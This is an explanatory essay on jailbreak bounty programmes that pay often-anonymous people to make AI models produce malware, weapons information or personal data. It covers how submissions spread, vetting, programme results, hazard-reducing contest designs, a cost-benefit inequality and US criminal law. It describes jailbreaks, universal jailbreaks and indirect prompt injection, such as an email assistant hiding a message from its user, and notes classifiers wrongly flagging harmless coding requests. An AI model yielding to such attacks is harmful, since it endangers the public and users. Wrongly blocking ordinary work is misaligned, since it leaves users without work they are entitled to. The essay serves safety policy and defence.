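# Legal and ethical limits on paying anonymous people to elicit dangerous model outputs

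## How a bounty for dangerous outputs works, and from whom participants are anonymous

A bounty is money promised to whoever produces a specified finding first or best. Software companies have long offered bounties for reports of flaws in their products. In recent years, AI developers and contest organisers have begun to offer them for outputs that an AI model should never give, such as working malware, instructions for a weapon or a private person's home address.

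The sponsor, often the model's developer, funds the bounty and sets its goals. The participants are the people who try to win it, whether or not they are ever paid. A platform usually acts as an intermediary between the two. It registers participants, collects their submissions and often pays them. In an open contest, anyone may take part by registering an account, while a vetted programme admits only invited people or approved applicants.

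Participants look for a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give content its safeguards exist to block. These safeguards include training the model to refuse and adding classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and stop harmful requests or answers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests that are probably harmless but that the developer blocks out of caution. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. The largest prizes go to universal jailbreaks, which sponsors define with a specific test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt to get all five of its biosafety questions answered from a clean chat without setting off moderation.

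### Why a sponsor pays for an output it does not want

The sponsor wants to learn whether and how a model can be made to produce weapon instructions, before someone with worse intentions finds out. It has no use for the instructions themselves. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof, and aims for itself and its safety partners to find the major jailbreaks first. If Anthropic is right, jailbreaks exist with or without a bounty, and offering the bounty raises the chance that someone well-intentioned finds them early.

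Bounty payments matter because people who find jailbreaks have other outlets for them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads the non-profit FAR.AI, cite Anthropic's earlier argument that a malicious finder with no legitimate, well-paid channel may sell a jailbreak on a black market. Many other finders post theirs on X. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have called such bounties a potentially useful strategy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

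Rewards vary widely. 0DIN, a bounty programme that Mozilla runs for flaws in other companies' generative AI, pays from $500 to $15,000. OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000 in July, still well below its top payout of $172,000 for conventional flaws (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

### The path of one submission

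Some bounty programmes collect little information at registration. 0DIN requires an email address, a password, a country code and a first and last name. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company, runs open contests on a site called the Arena and allows one account per person. Its general rules exclude minors and entrants from Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba. OpenAI's vetted programme requires more, as applicants must give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

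The participant then gets access to a model, which may be a product that anyone can use or something unreleased. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a programme that gave invited participants access to classifiers before the company deployed them publicly. What a model may produce depends heavily on how much protection remains on it. Gray Swan's chief executive told Fortune that the public Arena offers only models with their guardrails on. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, adds that the company's private arenas sometimes offer models without guardrails to vetted participants under NDAs.

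A successful attempt produces the dangerous text before anyone submits it. The answer appears on the participant's screen and usually also on the servers of the company running the model. The participant can then keep a copy, which no later step can remove. The volume can be large. *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, a summary by HackerOne, the US bounty platform that helped run an open contest in February 2025, reports more than 300,000 chat interactions. Most attempts in such a contest fail, but a partial success may still produce hazardous fragments, and sponsors sometimes receive those too. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* lists "raw attempt data" as well as transcripts among the deliverables for private clients.

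To claim the bounty, the participant submits the transcript, which gives the platform a copy if it did not already have one. According to 0DIN's *Bug Bounty Program QuickStart Guide*, a submission should include the text of the prompt, the model's response, the model and interface used, and any supporting screenshots or recordings. 0DIN recommends sending a high-level abstract first, and replies within three business days on whether the flaw is in scope and what it might pay. This can keep the platform from receiving hazardous material it would have rejected, but the participant still has a copy.

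Judging exposes outputs to more readers. In a contest Gray Swan ran for the DEF CON hacker conference, an automatic grader ruled on each entry immediately, and staff and invited security experts heard appeals. In an earlier Gray Swan contest on AI agents, experts from the British and American government AI institutes calibrated the judging and decided appeals, so outputs also reached government bodies. On HackerOne, the sponsor's security team sees a report immediately, and HackerOne staff who triage reports or mediate disputes may read and comment on it.

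Participants often cannot tell in advance how judges will grade their submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade submissions against unpublished rubrics and have a reputational motive to grade them low. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks with five bands, from "None" to "Critical". Judges score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it, then add up the scores. Judges may raise the resulting band but not lower it.

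Paying a participant requires a payee and an amount, but not the dangerous text. Gray Swan pays through Stripe, a payment processor, once a participant's total winnings exceed $100. A HackerOne guide from 2024 listed PayPal, bank transfer and Bitcoin through the exchange Coinbase as payment options.

Copies of a submission can spread further during storage and repair. 0DIN contacts the developer of the affected model, which may opt to receive the full report, and publishes a model flaw only once it judges that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. According to 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty*, every validated submission also becomes a test probe, a finding for a customer or a signal for evaluating models. Entrants to the Arena grant Gray Swan and its partners an irrevocable, worldwide licence to use and share their submissions for any purpose. Not every recipient necessarily gets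 the raw answer, since a probe may need only the prompt, but a sponsor that has not set limits in advance may find it hard to list everyone who holds the text.

Fixes for reported jailbreaks are usually partial. After Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Although that report did not come through a bounty, paid submissions are used for the same kind of repair.

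### How this differs from a software bug bounty

In an ordinary bug bounty, participants report flaws. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* define a vulnerability as a software bug that would let an attacker violate a stated security policy. Microsoft asks people who report one for details such as the type of issue and the affected product and version. A researcher can often prove that the flaw exists with a harmless demonstration, and the report loses most of its danger once users install the patch.

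When a model produces a dangerous output, the flaw is that its safeguards failed, and the natural evidence is the output itself. That output can remain dangerous after the developer fixes the flaw. A correct recipe for a toxic agent stays correct after the developer blocks the prompt that produced it, and a home address still shows where someone lives. Depending on the country and the content, possessing or sharing the text may also be illegal, whether or not the model has been fixed.

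The two kinds of bounty overlap. Software reports can include attack code or customers' records, and HackerOne tells researchers to leave other people's personal data out of them. A researcher can usually prove a software bug without that data, but when the bounty is for extracting personal data from a model, the data is the finding. Many jailbreak outputs, meanwhile, are harmless. How hazardous a transcript is depends on what it adds to what people can already get. When Anthropic checked the attack code in the Amazon report, every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

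Rules on publication have diverged as well. Under HackerOne's default setting, a report on a resolved flaw becomes public within 30 days unless one side objects. OpenAI's biology bounty puts all prompts, completions, findings and communications under an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think such agreements protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public, and want participants to be free to discuss their work at a high level after a fix or a set period. They would still keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential.

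Many companies exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties. OpenAI (2026) excluded them from the Safety Bug Bounty it opened in March, and directs researchers to periodic private campaigns instead. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no way to report vulnerabilities of any kind, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

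### Four kinds of anonymity

People call a participant "anonymous" in several very different situations. Strictly, the word means unidentified to everyone in the programme, including whoever pays. A pseudonymous participant uses a stable username, but at least one party may know their legal identity. A more useful description specifies whether the person is anonymous to the public, the sponsor, the platform, or the bank or payment processor.

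On HackerOne, researchers can be anonymous to the public and the sponsor, but not to the platform if they want to be paid. The company encourages researchers who prefer anonymity to submit under a pseudonym. Anthropic, in its software bounty there, tells testers to open accounts with a HackerOne alias address and to supply their handle, so it can deal with them without learning a legal name. But HackerOne gives no monetary award without a valid tax form and an approved identity verification, according to its *Tax Forms* page. At 0DIN, finders "may remain anonymous" in the published advisory, but must send government photo identification to be paid, because "we must know who we are paying". Mozilla is both sponsor and platform in that programme, so a finder who wants the money can be anonymous only to the public.

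The table gives some typical combinations. Each cell holds what that party knows about the person.

| Participant | Public | Sponsor | Platform | Bank or payment processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner on a platform that checks identity and passes on only a handle | Username | Username | Legal name, checked | Legal name |
| Member of a vetted programme, screened by the sponsor itself, who has won nothing | Nothing | Name, affiliation, experience | Account name | Nothing |
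| Winner who takes public credit and gives the bounty to charity | Real name | Real name | Real name | Nothing |
| Registrant in an open contest who never wins | Username | Username | Email address, unchecked details | Nothing |
| Team member whose captain collects the prize | Username | Username | Email address, unchecked details | Captain's name only |

Knowing who someone is does not reveal what they mean to do. Anthropic makes a related point about penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. The same request to a model can be legitimate or harmful, depending on who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A passport can help establish who is doing the work, but not whether they will delete the transcript or sell it. 0DIN addresses intent by requiring participants not to exploit a flaw for their own gain, which amounts to a promise.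 A sponsor may also have fair grounds to trust a username with years of careful reports behind it, without knowing whose it is.

Good intentions do not make up for not knowing who a person is. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered export controls on two Anthropic models, which required the company to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including people with harmless purposes.

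### The example programme

An invented case helps show how these problems occur together. A sponsor in the United States opens a contest on a platform, and 400 people register under usernames, apparently from 30 countries. The sponsor invites them to make its model produce malware, weapons information and personal data. Twelve participants win $5,000 each, $60,000 in all. The scale is realistic, since the February 2025 contest drew 339 participants and paid four teams $55,000, by HackerOne's count.

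Participants end up with different material depending on the target class. Malware is code someone could run, and weapons information is knowledge someone could act on or pass along. Personal data concerns a third person, who never registered for the contest and probably does not know about it.

If the platform checks identity only when it pays, it will learn the names of the 12 people it pays but not of the other 388 registrants. Any of those 388 may have obtained equally dangerous text and kept it instead of submitting it.

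## Deciding whether to pay strangers at all

The sponsor of the example programme can run an open contest, admit only people it has vetted, or offer no bounty. A developer that offers no bounty can still test its model using its own staff, contractors, government institutes and other AI systems. For instance, OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 and kept it in-house because it worked too well to release, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*. Paying strangers makes sense only if they find flaws that such testing misses and finding those flaws is worth the added danger.

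### The case for an open contest

Supporters of open contests argue mostly that they attract a wider variety of people. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises more than 23,000 people who think differently from any internal team and bring techniques from other languages and cultures. The company's chief executive told Kahn that the top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Learn Prompting, the training company that runs the HackAPrompt contest, says half the winners of its first edition had no experience in AI, cybersecurity or red teaming (attacking a system to test it). A sponsor selecting by CV would probably not have chosen these people.

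Open contests also produce attacks that nobody wrote down in advance. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a speaker for the Arena argues that standard benchmarks use fixed tasks and attacks that do not adapt, so a good score can give a false sense of security. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), similarly describes contests as a way to measure how defences hold up against people who keep changing their methods.

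A large crowd may matter less than these arguments suggest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results of a Gray Swan contest with 464 participants. The crowd may mainly be a way to find those few. That still favours letting anyone enter at the start, since nobody knows who they will be, but the most hazardous tasks need not be open to everyone. Gray Swan already invites top performers from its public contests to work on private tests.

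Supporters also value independence from the developer. HackerOne argues that people who habitually look for flaws complement the staff who build the defences. A contest can also compare several developers' models. Dziemian and colleagues published success rates for 13 models, from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and participants did not know which model they were attacking. That contest was only partly independent, because AI developers sponsored it together with Britain's AI Security Institute, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-authored the study.

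Finally, open contests admit people whom a vetted programme would reject or deter. Someone without a degree or an employer has little to write on a form that asks for affiliation and experience. Others have the credentials but cannot safely attach their name to weapons-related prompts, because their employer forbids such work or their government punishes it. They may be able to report a serious flaw only under a username. This argument supports hiding a person's name from the public and the sponsor more than full anonymity, since a platform can know a name without sharing it. But that does little to help someone who fears the platform or a government that can compel it to hand over records.

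### The case for vetting

Sponsors of vetted programmes give practical as well as safety reasons for vetting. When Anthropic announced its first invited search for universal jailbreaks, in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, it said that starting with invitations would let it refine its processes and give participants timely feedback. OpenAI calls the people it invites to its biology bounty "trusted bio red-teamers", which is closer to a claim about their character than a practical reason.

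Vetting gives limited evidence of an applicant's character. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic chose participants for its first programme. About 800 people applied, and the company invited 405. Applicants answered open-ended questions, and a Claude model scored their answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. This probably removed careless applicants and those who stated bad intentions, but a dishonest applicant who writes well could still score highly on ethics.

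Later rounds suggest that some invited people used their access for things other than testing. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did not count queries from users whose requests the classifiers rarely blocked, because those users might not have been testing at all. Anthropic also replaced general credits for its models with access to one designated model, partly to prevent misuse. The screening did not stop people from using free credits for ordinary work, though this is a small abuse compared with selling a weapons transcript.

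Vetting still reduces the number of people who obtain dangerous text, and it gives the sponsor someone to contact if that text later turns up elsewhere. It also lets the sponsor keep a barred person out of future rounds, since someone known only by a username may register again under a new one.

### The case against any bounty

Opponents can object that paying people trains them in a harmful skill and then rewards them for it. Valen Tagliabue, for example, came to HackAPrompt with a background in psychology and biology and won its first edition, according to Yanni in *HackAPrompt 2.0 x OpenAI*. He later became the first person to pass all eight levels of Anthropic's public challenge. Supporters can call this a success because the contest turned a novice into a capable tester. But the same contest gave practice to more than 3,000 people, according to Learn Prompting's *Announcing HackAPrompt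 2.0* (2025), and nobody selected the others.

It is unclear how long such a skill stays useful. Gray Swan's chief executive recalled that when the Arena opened in September 2024, clever participants could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. Developers have since strengthened their models, and contests against AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, require more technical knowledge. Practice on a 2024 chatbot may therefore help little against a 2026 agent. But the skill is less likely to go out of date if contests keep giving participants practice on newer models.

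A second objection is that a sponsor shares responsibility for the output it requests. A company that releases a model can foresee that some users will misuse it, but a sponsor asks for a specific dangerous output and pays on delivery. Many people hold that someone who requests an act shares responsibility for it in a way that someone who merely fails to prevent it does not. A sponsor can answer that it is paying for a test, much as a bank might hire someone to break into its own vault. That comparison holds only until the test ends, because the burglar returns the money but a participant can keep the text. If the text spreads, it puts at risk members of the public who never agreed to the test.

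The sponsor's share of responsibility seems to grow with its control over the request. If it writes the questions, it decides how dangerous a correct answer would be. If it rewards whatever participants bring, it has less control over the hazard, but it has also told them that anything might earn money. The sponsor bears some responsibility in either case, although participants' later choices remain their own.

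The third objection is that successful outputs spread, and most of the people who obtain them never appear on a list of winners. In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, 339 people passed the first question and four passed the eighth, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). So 335 people received no prize but got at least one answer about chemical weapons that an automatic grader accepted as detailed. Anthropic was interested in the four who passed every question, since a universal jailbreak is what would help a novice through a long process, but the larger number matters more for the spread of individual answers.

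### What a contest adds to what attackers already have

The usual reply to these objections is that attackers would learn all this anyway. That may be true, depending on what the contest offers beyond a model anyone can already use.

If a contest uses the same model and safeguards as the public product, a malicious person could try the same prompts at home. The contest adds money and practice partners, and perhaps permission to make attempts that would otherwise get an account banned. It may also draw in people who would never have tried. Public access is therefore a reason to worry less about the contest helping determined attackers, but not about it recruiting new ones. HackAPrompt aimed its publicity at such recruits, telling them that they needed no prior experience to win.

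Paying strangers to attack an unreleased model gives them a head start, because nobody outside the company could have attacked it yet. Gray Swan's agent contest of March and April 2025 tested 22 models, several of them not yet public, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The developer also learns of flaws early and may fix them before the model reaches millions of users. The contest is a bad trade if participants can keep what they learn and the developer releases the model without a fix.

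The decision also depends on how easily people can break the public alternatives, which varies widely. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated the cost of making each of four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attempts to break them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each cost less than $300 to break. Later models also differ. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt would break the chemical-weapons safeguards at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone who can get an answer from a weak model for $300 gains little from a contest on that model, but could learn something new from a contest on a model that has withstood attempts to break it, provided it can supply information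 the weak one can't.

The reply is strongest for downloadable models, which anyone can run privately, with no account to lose and no company watching. An open contest targeting OpenAI's gpt-oss, one such model, drew more than 600 submissions, according to Durner, who took part. Such a contest gives people little access they didn't already have, but its benefits may also be smaller, since the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. The findings mainly help it train the next model.

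An attack on one model can also work on others. CAISI found that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. A sponsor that offers a prize for breaking the most robust model may therefore be paying for an attack that also works on its competitors' models. Contests on less robust models carry less of this risk. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks on Qwen, an openly available Chinese model, after checking that none worked on any of the closed models.

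Many contests tell participants whether an answer is good enough, which doesn't happen in ordinary use of a model, and sponsors may overlook this difference. Anthropic acknowledged that its automatic grader gave participants a tighter feedback loop than a real attacker would have, since an attacker could check dangerous instructions only by trying to follow them. The company was showing that its test was harsher than real life, but the feedback also means that a participant can leave with an answer and a signal that it is sound. The signal is imperfect, as Sharma and colleagues found that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than those of an unprotected model.

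The reply is therefore convincing when the model is public or downloadable, people can already break it easily, and nobody grades the hazardous detail in its answers. It is weak when the model is unreleased or unprotected and a grader checks its answers against expert material.

### What the programmes found

HackAPrompt 2.0 exposed the widest public to weapons content. OpenAI sponsored its 2025 track on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, which Learn Prompting's original plan had placed under the heading for beginners. The $50,000 prize pool included $15,000 for successful jailbreaks, $20,000 for the shortest, and $15,000 for the funniest, strangest and most unusual. The organisers later raised the total to $65,000 and added challenges for universal jailbreaks, according to Learn Prompting's *4 New CBRNE Challenges + a $65,000 Prize Pool*. These announcements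 came out while the track was still running, so they contain no results.

The prize categories are questionable for a safety programme. Short jailbreaks are easy to copy and remember, and a jailbreak's humour has no clear connection with its risk. Such prizes may keep a crowd interested, and unusual attacks can reveal blind spots, but more than half the original prize money went to qualities other than how much a jailbreak unlocked.

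Anthropic's public challenge was much narrower. Participants had a week to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four passed all eight levels, all in the final two days, but Anthropic judged that only one had used a universal jailbreak and that another was borderline. The company didn't announce cash prizes until the third day, so some people presumably began without expecting money.

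Gray Swan's contests have moved from chatbots towards agents. Its first contest, in September and October 2024, had 631 participants, 25 models and $40,000 in prizes, according to Gray Swan (2024). The contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied also offered $40,000. It tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Over three weeks, participants made about 272,000 attempts in 41 simulated scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model.

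Successful attacks in that contest rose roughly in line with attempts and showed no sign of levelling off. If attacks are plentiful, blocking one does little to slow an attacker who can find another. The value of a bounty then lies in fixes that stop whole families of attacks, and in learning how weak the defence is. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios, which gives developers broader weaknesses to fix.

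The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection AI, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In October Gray Swan opened its largest contest yet, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. It ran for three weeks and tested agents in the software setups that customers use. Kahn covered its launch, and the Beam report describes it without giving results. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) also announced a $100,000 contest, an online game for "anyone who can type".

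Among the organisations running vetted programmes, Anthropic has published the most. In its first programme, 183 of the 405 people invited were active, and they spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months trying to get ten weapons-related questions answered. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unprotected model would give. Anthropic paid out $95,000. In 2025 the company raised the top reward to $25,000 for a new round, then moved participants to a continuing invited programme on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025).

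Later invited rounds did find universal jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues tested four successive defence systems, with maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted a flaw as high-risk if one attack got more than five of eight questions answered in enough detail. The oldest system had 13 high-risk flaws in 695,000 queries, and four of them worked on all eight questions. The newest had one high-risk flaw in about 198,000 queries, and it was not universal.

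OpenAI's biology bounty began in July 2025, with a second round on GPT-5 that autumn and a third on GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In July 2026 the company made the programme permanent and moved it to GPT-5.6. The early rounds asked applicants for more than the current one does. OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) both required a name, an affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. OpenAI's announcements give no results from any round, and participants cannot share any because a confidentiality agreement covers everything.

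| Programme | Entry | Effort | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt 2.0 weapons track, 2025 | Open | No figures in its announcements | $50,000 pool, later $65,000 | No figures in its announcements |
| Anthropic public challenge, February 2025 | Open | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | $55,000 paid | One universal jailbreak and one borderline |
| Gray Swan agent study (Dziemian and colleagues) | Open | 464 people, about 272,000 attempts | $40,000 pool | 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models |
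| Gray Swan challenge, October 2026 | Open | No figures in the launch coverage | $300,000 pool | No figures in the Beam report |
| Anthropic's first invited programme (Sharma and colleagues) | Vetted | 183 active people, about 4,720 hours | $95,000 paid | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's later invited rounds (Cunningham and colleagues) | Vetted | About 1.7 million queries | Up to $25,000–$35,000 per reward | 21 high-risk flaws, five of them universal |
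| OpenAI biology bounty, 2025–2026 | Vetted | No figures in its announcements | $50,000 top reward since July 2026 | No figures in its announcements |

Anthropic's results do not show whether strangers are better attackers than invited people, because the two groups attacked different systems under different rules. The public found a universal jailbreak in a week, while invited participants found none in two months. Prize money came to about $15 per estimated hour of work for the public and about $20 for the invited group. But the invited group faced a prototype too strict for any company to sell, which would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Its members also had to answer ten questions rather than the public's eight, and for most of the programme they could resubmit each report only once.

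Comparisons with Gray Swan's figures are even harder. In one of its simulated tasks, an attack succeeded if an email assistant marked an important message as read and hid this from the user. That is a real failure, but it is not equivalent to a universal jailbreak for weapons questions, so a sponsor can't judge relative value by dividing the prize money by the number of successes. Participants could also see more of the agent's situation than a real attacker usually would, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks of that type, not as the frequency of attacks in the real world.

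Invited bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in the third of the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Expert testers working outside the bounty did find some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and a sponsor with access to such experts may learn more from them than from a bounty. Cunningham and colleagues do not report what the experts cost or whether they would have missed flaws that the bounty found.

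### Tasks that lower the hazard

Whoever enters, the sponsor can make a successful attack less dangerous, most simply by making the forbidden output harmless. At a contest held with a 2024 machine-learning conference, teams hid a secret string in a model's instructions and others tried to extract it. Every defence failed at least once. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes the more than 137,000 conversations that the organisers released. They judged the risk of releasing them very limited, whereas no responsible sponsor could release transcripts containing real weapons information.

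Harmless tasks can attract serious effort. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports 621 registered participants and 370,724 submissions for a prize pool of $10,000. Each level combined a scenario, a model and a defence on a test system, and teams earned bonus points for solving levels that few others solved. Gray Swan also runs its agent contests in simulated environments. It has outsiders test whether an agent could escape, and requires a human to supervise each agent.

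Stand-in tasks work better for testing agents than for testing weapons safeguards. An agent that sends fake customer records to a fake address has failed in the same way as one that leaks real records. But a harmless secret falls outside what a weapons classifier is trained to block. A sponsor could instead train a copy of the classifier to block a harmless subject and invite the public to break that copy. Anthropic says its classifiers can be adapted to any topic, so this seems feasible. It would test the general method but could miss gaps in the specific rules on weapons.

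Anthropic compromised in its first invited programme by choosing weapons questions whose answers it did not consider hazardous information. This makes each answer less dangerous while still testing the actual safeguard. The drawback is that a correct answer to a safer question is weaker evidence about the threat, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge when they recommend questions that real attackers would need answered. Criminal law also limits what a sponsor can request, so it may rule out some weapons questions entirely.

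The platform could also withhold the answer by running the participant's prompt, grading the output on its own servers and showing only whether the jailbreak worked. The participant would then have the jailbreak without seeing the dangerous answer. This works only if participants cannot run the same prompt on a public version of the model, and it slows them down because they cannot see what went wrong. Participants who do see answers need not send copies of them. Anthropic required message identifiers with each report, which let it retrieve the original exchange from its own records. A sponsor could accept those identifiers alone as the submission.

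Sponsors can also limit what they publish. Dziemian and colleagues released the software for their tests without most of the attacks. Each developer received the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, while the British and American government institutes received the full set. This stops the sponsor from adding to the spread of the attacks, but it does not control what participants kept.

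Accepting partial answers reduces the incentive to extract a complete one. In Anthropic's first invited programme, an answer passed once it reached half the score of an unprotected model's answer, and participants learned which answers had passed but not their scores. They had no financial reason to go further. However, participants succeeded mainly by exploiting the grading, so a pass did not always mean a dangerous output.

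Anthropic later moved in the opposite direction. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 5% bonus for each answer that reached three quarters of the unprotected model's detail, and smaller rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The company also gave participants earlier questions with their grading rubrics, which improved the quality of submissions. These changes make sense for research, but they also meant paying people to obtain fuller weapons answers and giving them a guide to what a full answer contains. That is easier to justify for an invited group than for 400 strangers.

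Finally, a sponsor can pay for a report about a flaw instead of a complete output. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks but pays for attacks that hijack agents if they work at least half the time. OpenAI may also pay for flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. Under a similar rule for jailbreaks, a sponsor could pay for a demonstration on a mild question and an explanation of why the safeguard failed, then test the most dangerous questions itself. Anthropic also accepts reports of universal jailbreaks that people find on social media and public forums, so it can learn about them without asking anyone to create a new attack.

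Participants may dislike being paid for explanations, since judging an explanation takes more discretion than checking whether five questions have answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave already complain that developers grade by unpublished rules. A sponsor that wants evidence that is less hazardous will have to publish clearer criteria, or participants may send full transcripts anyway to make sure they are paid.

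### A break-even test

A sponsor can set the benefits against the risks with a simple inequality. Running the bounty is worthwhile, on this reckoning, if

F × B > C + (N × q × H)

F is the number of serious flaws that the bounty finds and other testing would have missed. B is the average harm that fixing one of them prevents, after allowing for incomplete fixes and for the chance that no attacker would have found the flaw. C is the cost of the programme, including prizes. N is the number of people who obtain dangerous outputs, whether or not they win. The contest adds q to each such person's chance of causing serious harm, and H is the size of that harm.

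Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that the example programme finds three such flaws and that fixing each prevents an expected $200,000 of harm, for a total benefit of $600,000. Subtracting $60,000 for prizes and $140,000 for staff time leaves $400,000 to set against misuse. If 40 of the 400 registrants obtain dangerous outputs and one serious misuse would cause $50 million of harm, the programme breaks even when q, the added risk per person, is $400,000 ÷ (40 × $50 million), or 1 in 5,000. The benefits exceed the costs if q is lower. If one serious misuse would cause $5 billion of harm, the limit would fall to 1 in 500,000.

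The answer "attackers would learn anyway" is a claim about q. q may be close to zero for a public model that can already be broken for $300, and much higher for an unreleased model with a grader that confirms correct answers. Vetting should lower N and probably q, but it may also lower F if it keeps out people who would have found unusual flaws.

The inequality leaves out two of the ethical objections. Someone who thinks commissioning dangerous material is always wrong will not accept that enough useful findings can make up for it. The inequality also adds together gains and losses that fall on different people, since the sponsor gets a better product while the public carries most of the risk. A sponsor could partly meet the second objection by sharing its fixes with other developers, which would also raise B.

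A contest with 40 successful participants cannot confirm that q is below 1 in 5,000, so a sponsor that states such a figure is guessing. The sponsor has much better control over N and H, because it decides who sees hazardous answers and how harmful those answers can be.

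## Malware and weapons information: what criminal law lets a sponsor request

Criminal law limits what a sponsor can ask bounty participants to produce. A bounty combines four acts that the law treats separately: asking for dangerous text, producing it, holding it and passing it on. In the example programme, the sponsor asks for the text, the participant produces it with the sponsor's model, and either could then hold it or pass it on. Participants must also obey the law where they live, and the 400 registrants appear to live in 30 countries.

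Most offences involving weapons information and malware require proof of what a person knew or intended, usually that they had a criminal purpose or knew of someone else's. Banning the material itself would also punish a quarry engineer who reads the same page about explosives as a bomber, or a security tester who writes the same program as a thief.

This approach protects a sponsor that is running a real test, but it also means the sponsor has to consider participants' purposes. A sponsor that knows nothing about the people behind 400 usernames doesn't know if one of them is planning an attack, but US courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), this means believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation. Running an open contest probably doesn't meet that standard. A moderator who reads a participant's message about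 wanting to hurt people and tells colleagues not to look into it comes much closer.

### Weapons information in the United States

Section 842(p) of Title 18 of the US Code is the criminal statute that most closely fits a weapons bounty. It covers teaching or demonstrating how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, and distributing information about how to do so. Weapons of mass destruction include chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Information about only part of the process can count.

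A prosecutor must also prove that the defendant either intended the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or gave it to someone knowing that person intended to use it for one. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §842*, a 2026 copy of the statute with a plain summary, lists the same two alternatives. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

Section 842(p) does not list asking for information or keeping it, so a participant who obtains an answer about explosives and saves it has not broken that section. Passing the answer to someone the participant knows is planning a violent crime could break it. A participant who submits the answer to a sponsor that wants to fix its model has no reason to think the sponsor is planning violence. It is unsettled whether a developer "distributes" what its model writes for a user. Even if it does, the developer would still need to intend a violent crime or know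 that the participant intended one.

The statute took three Congresses to pass, partly because of concerns about free speech, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). A US Department of Justice report (1997), which found that bomb-making "cookbooks" were readily available, helped it pass. An abridged version of *Bomb-Making Online* notes that courts have read "distribution" in other laws to include email, and that a court might extend section 842(p) to advice on where to get ingredients or how to escape afterwards. Even if a court did not, prosecutors could probably charge such advice as conspiracy or aiding and abetting if they could prove the same guilty purpose.

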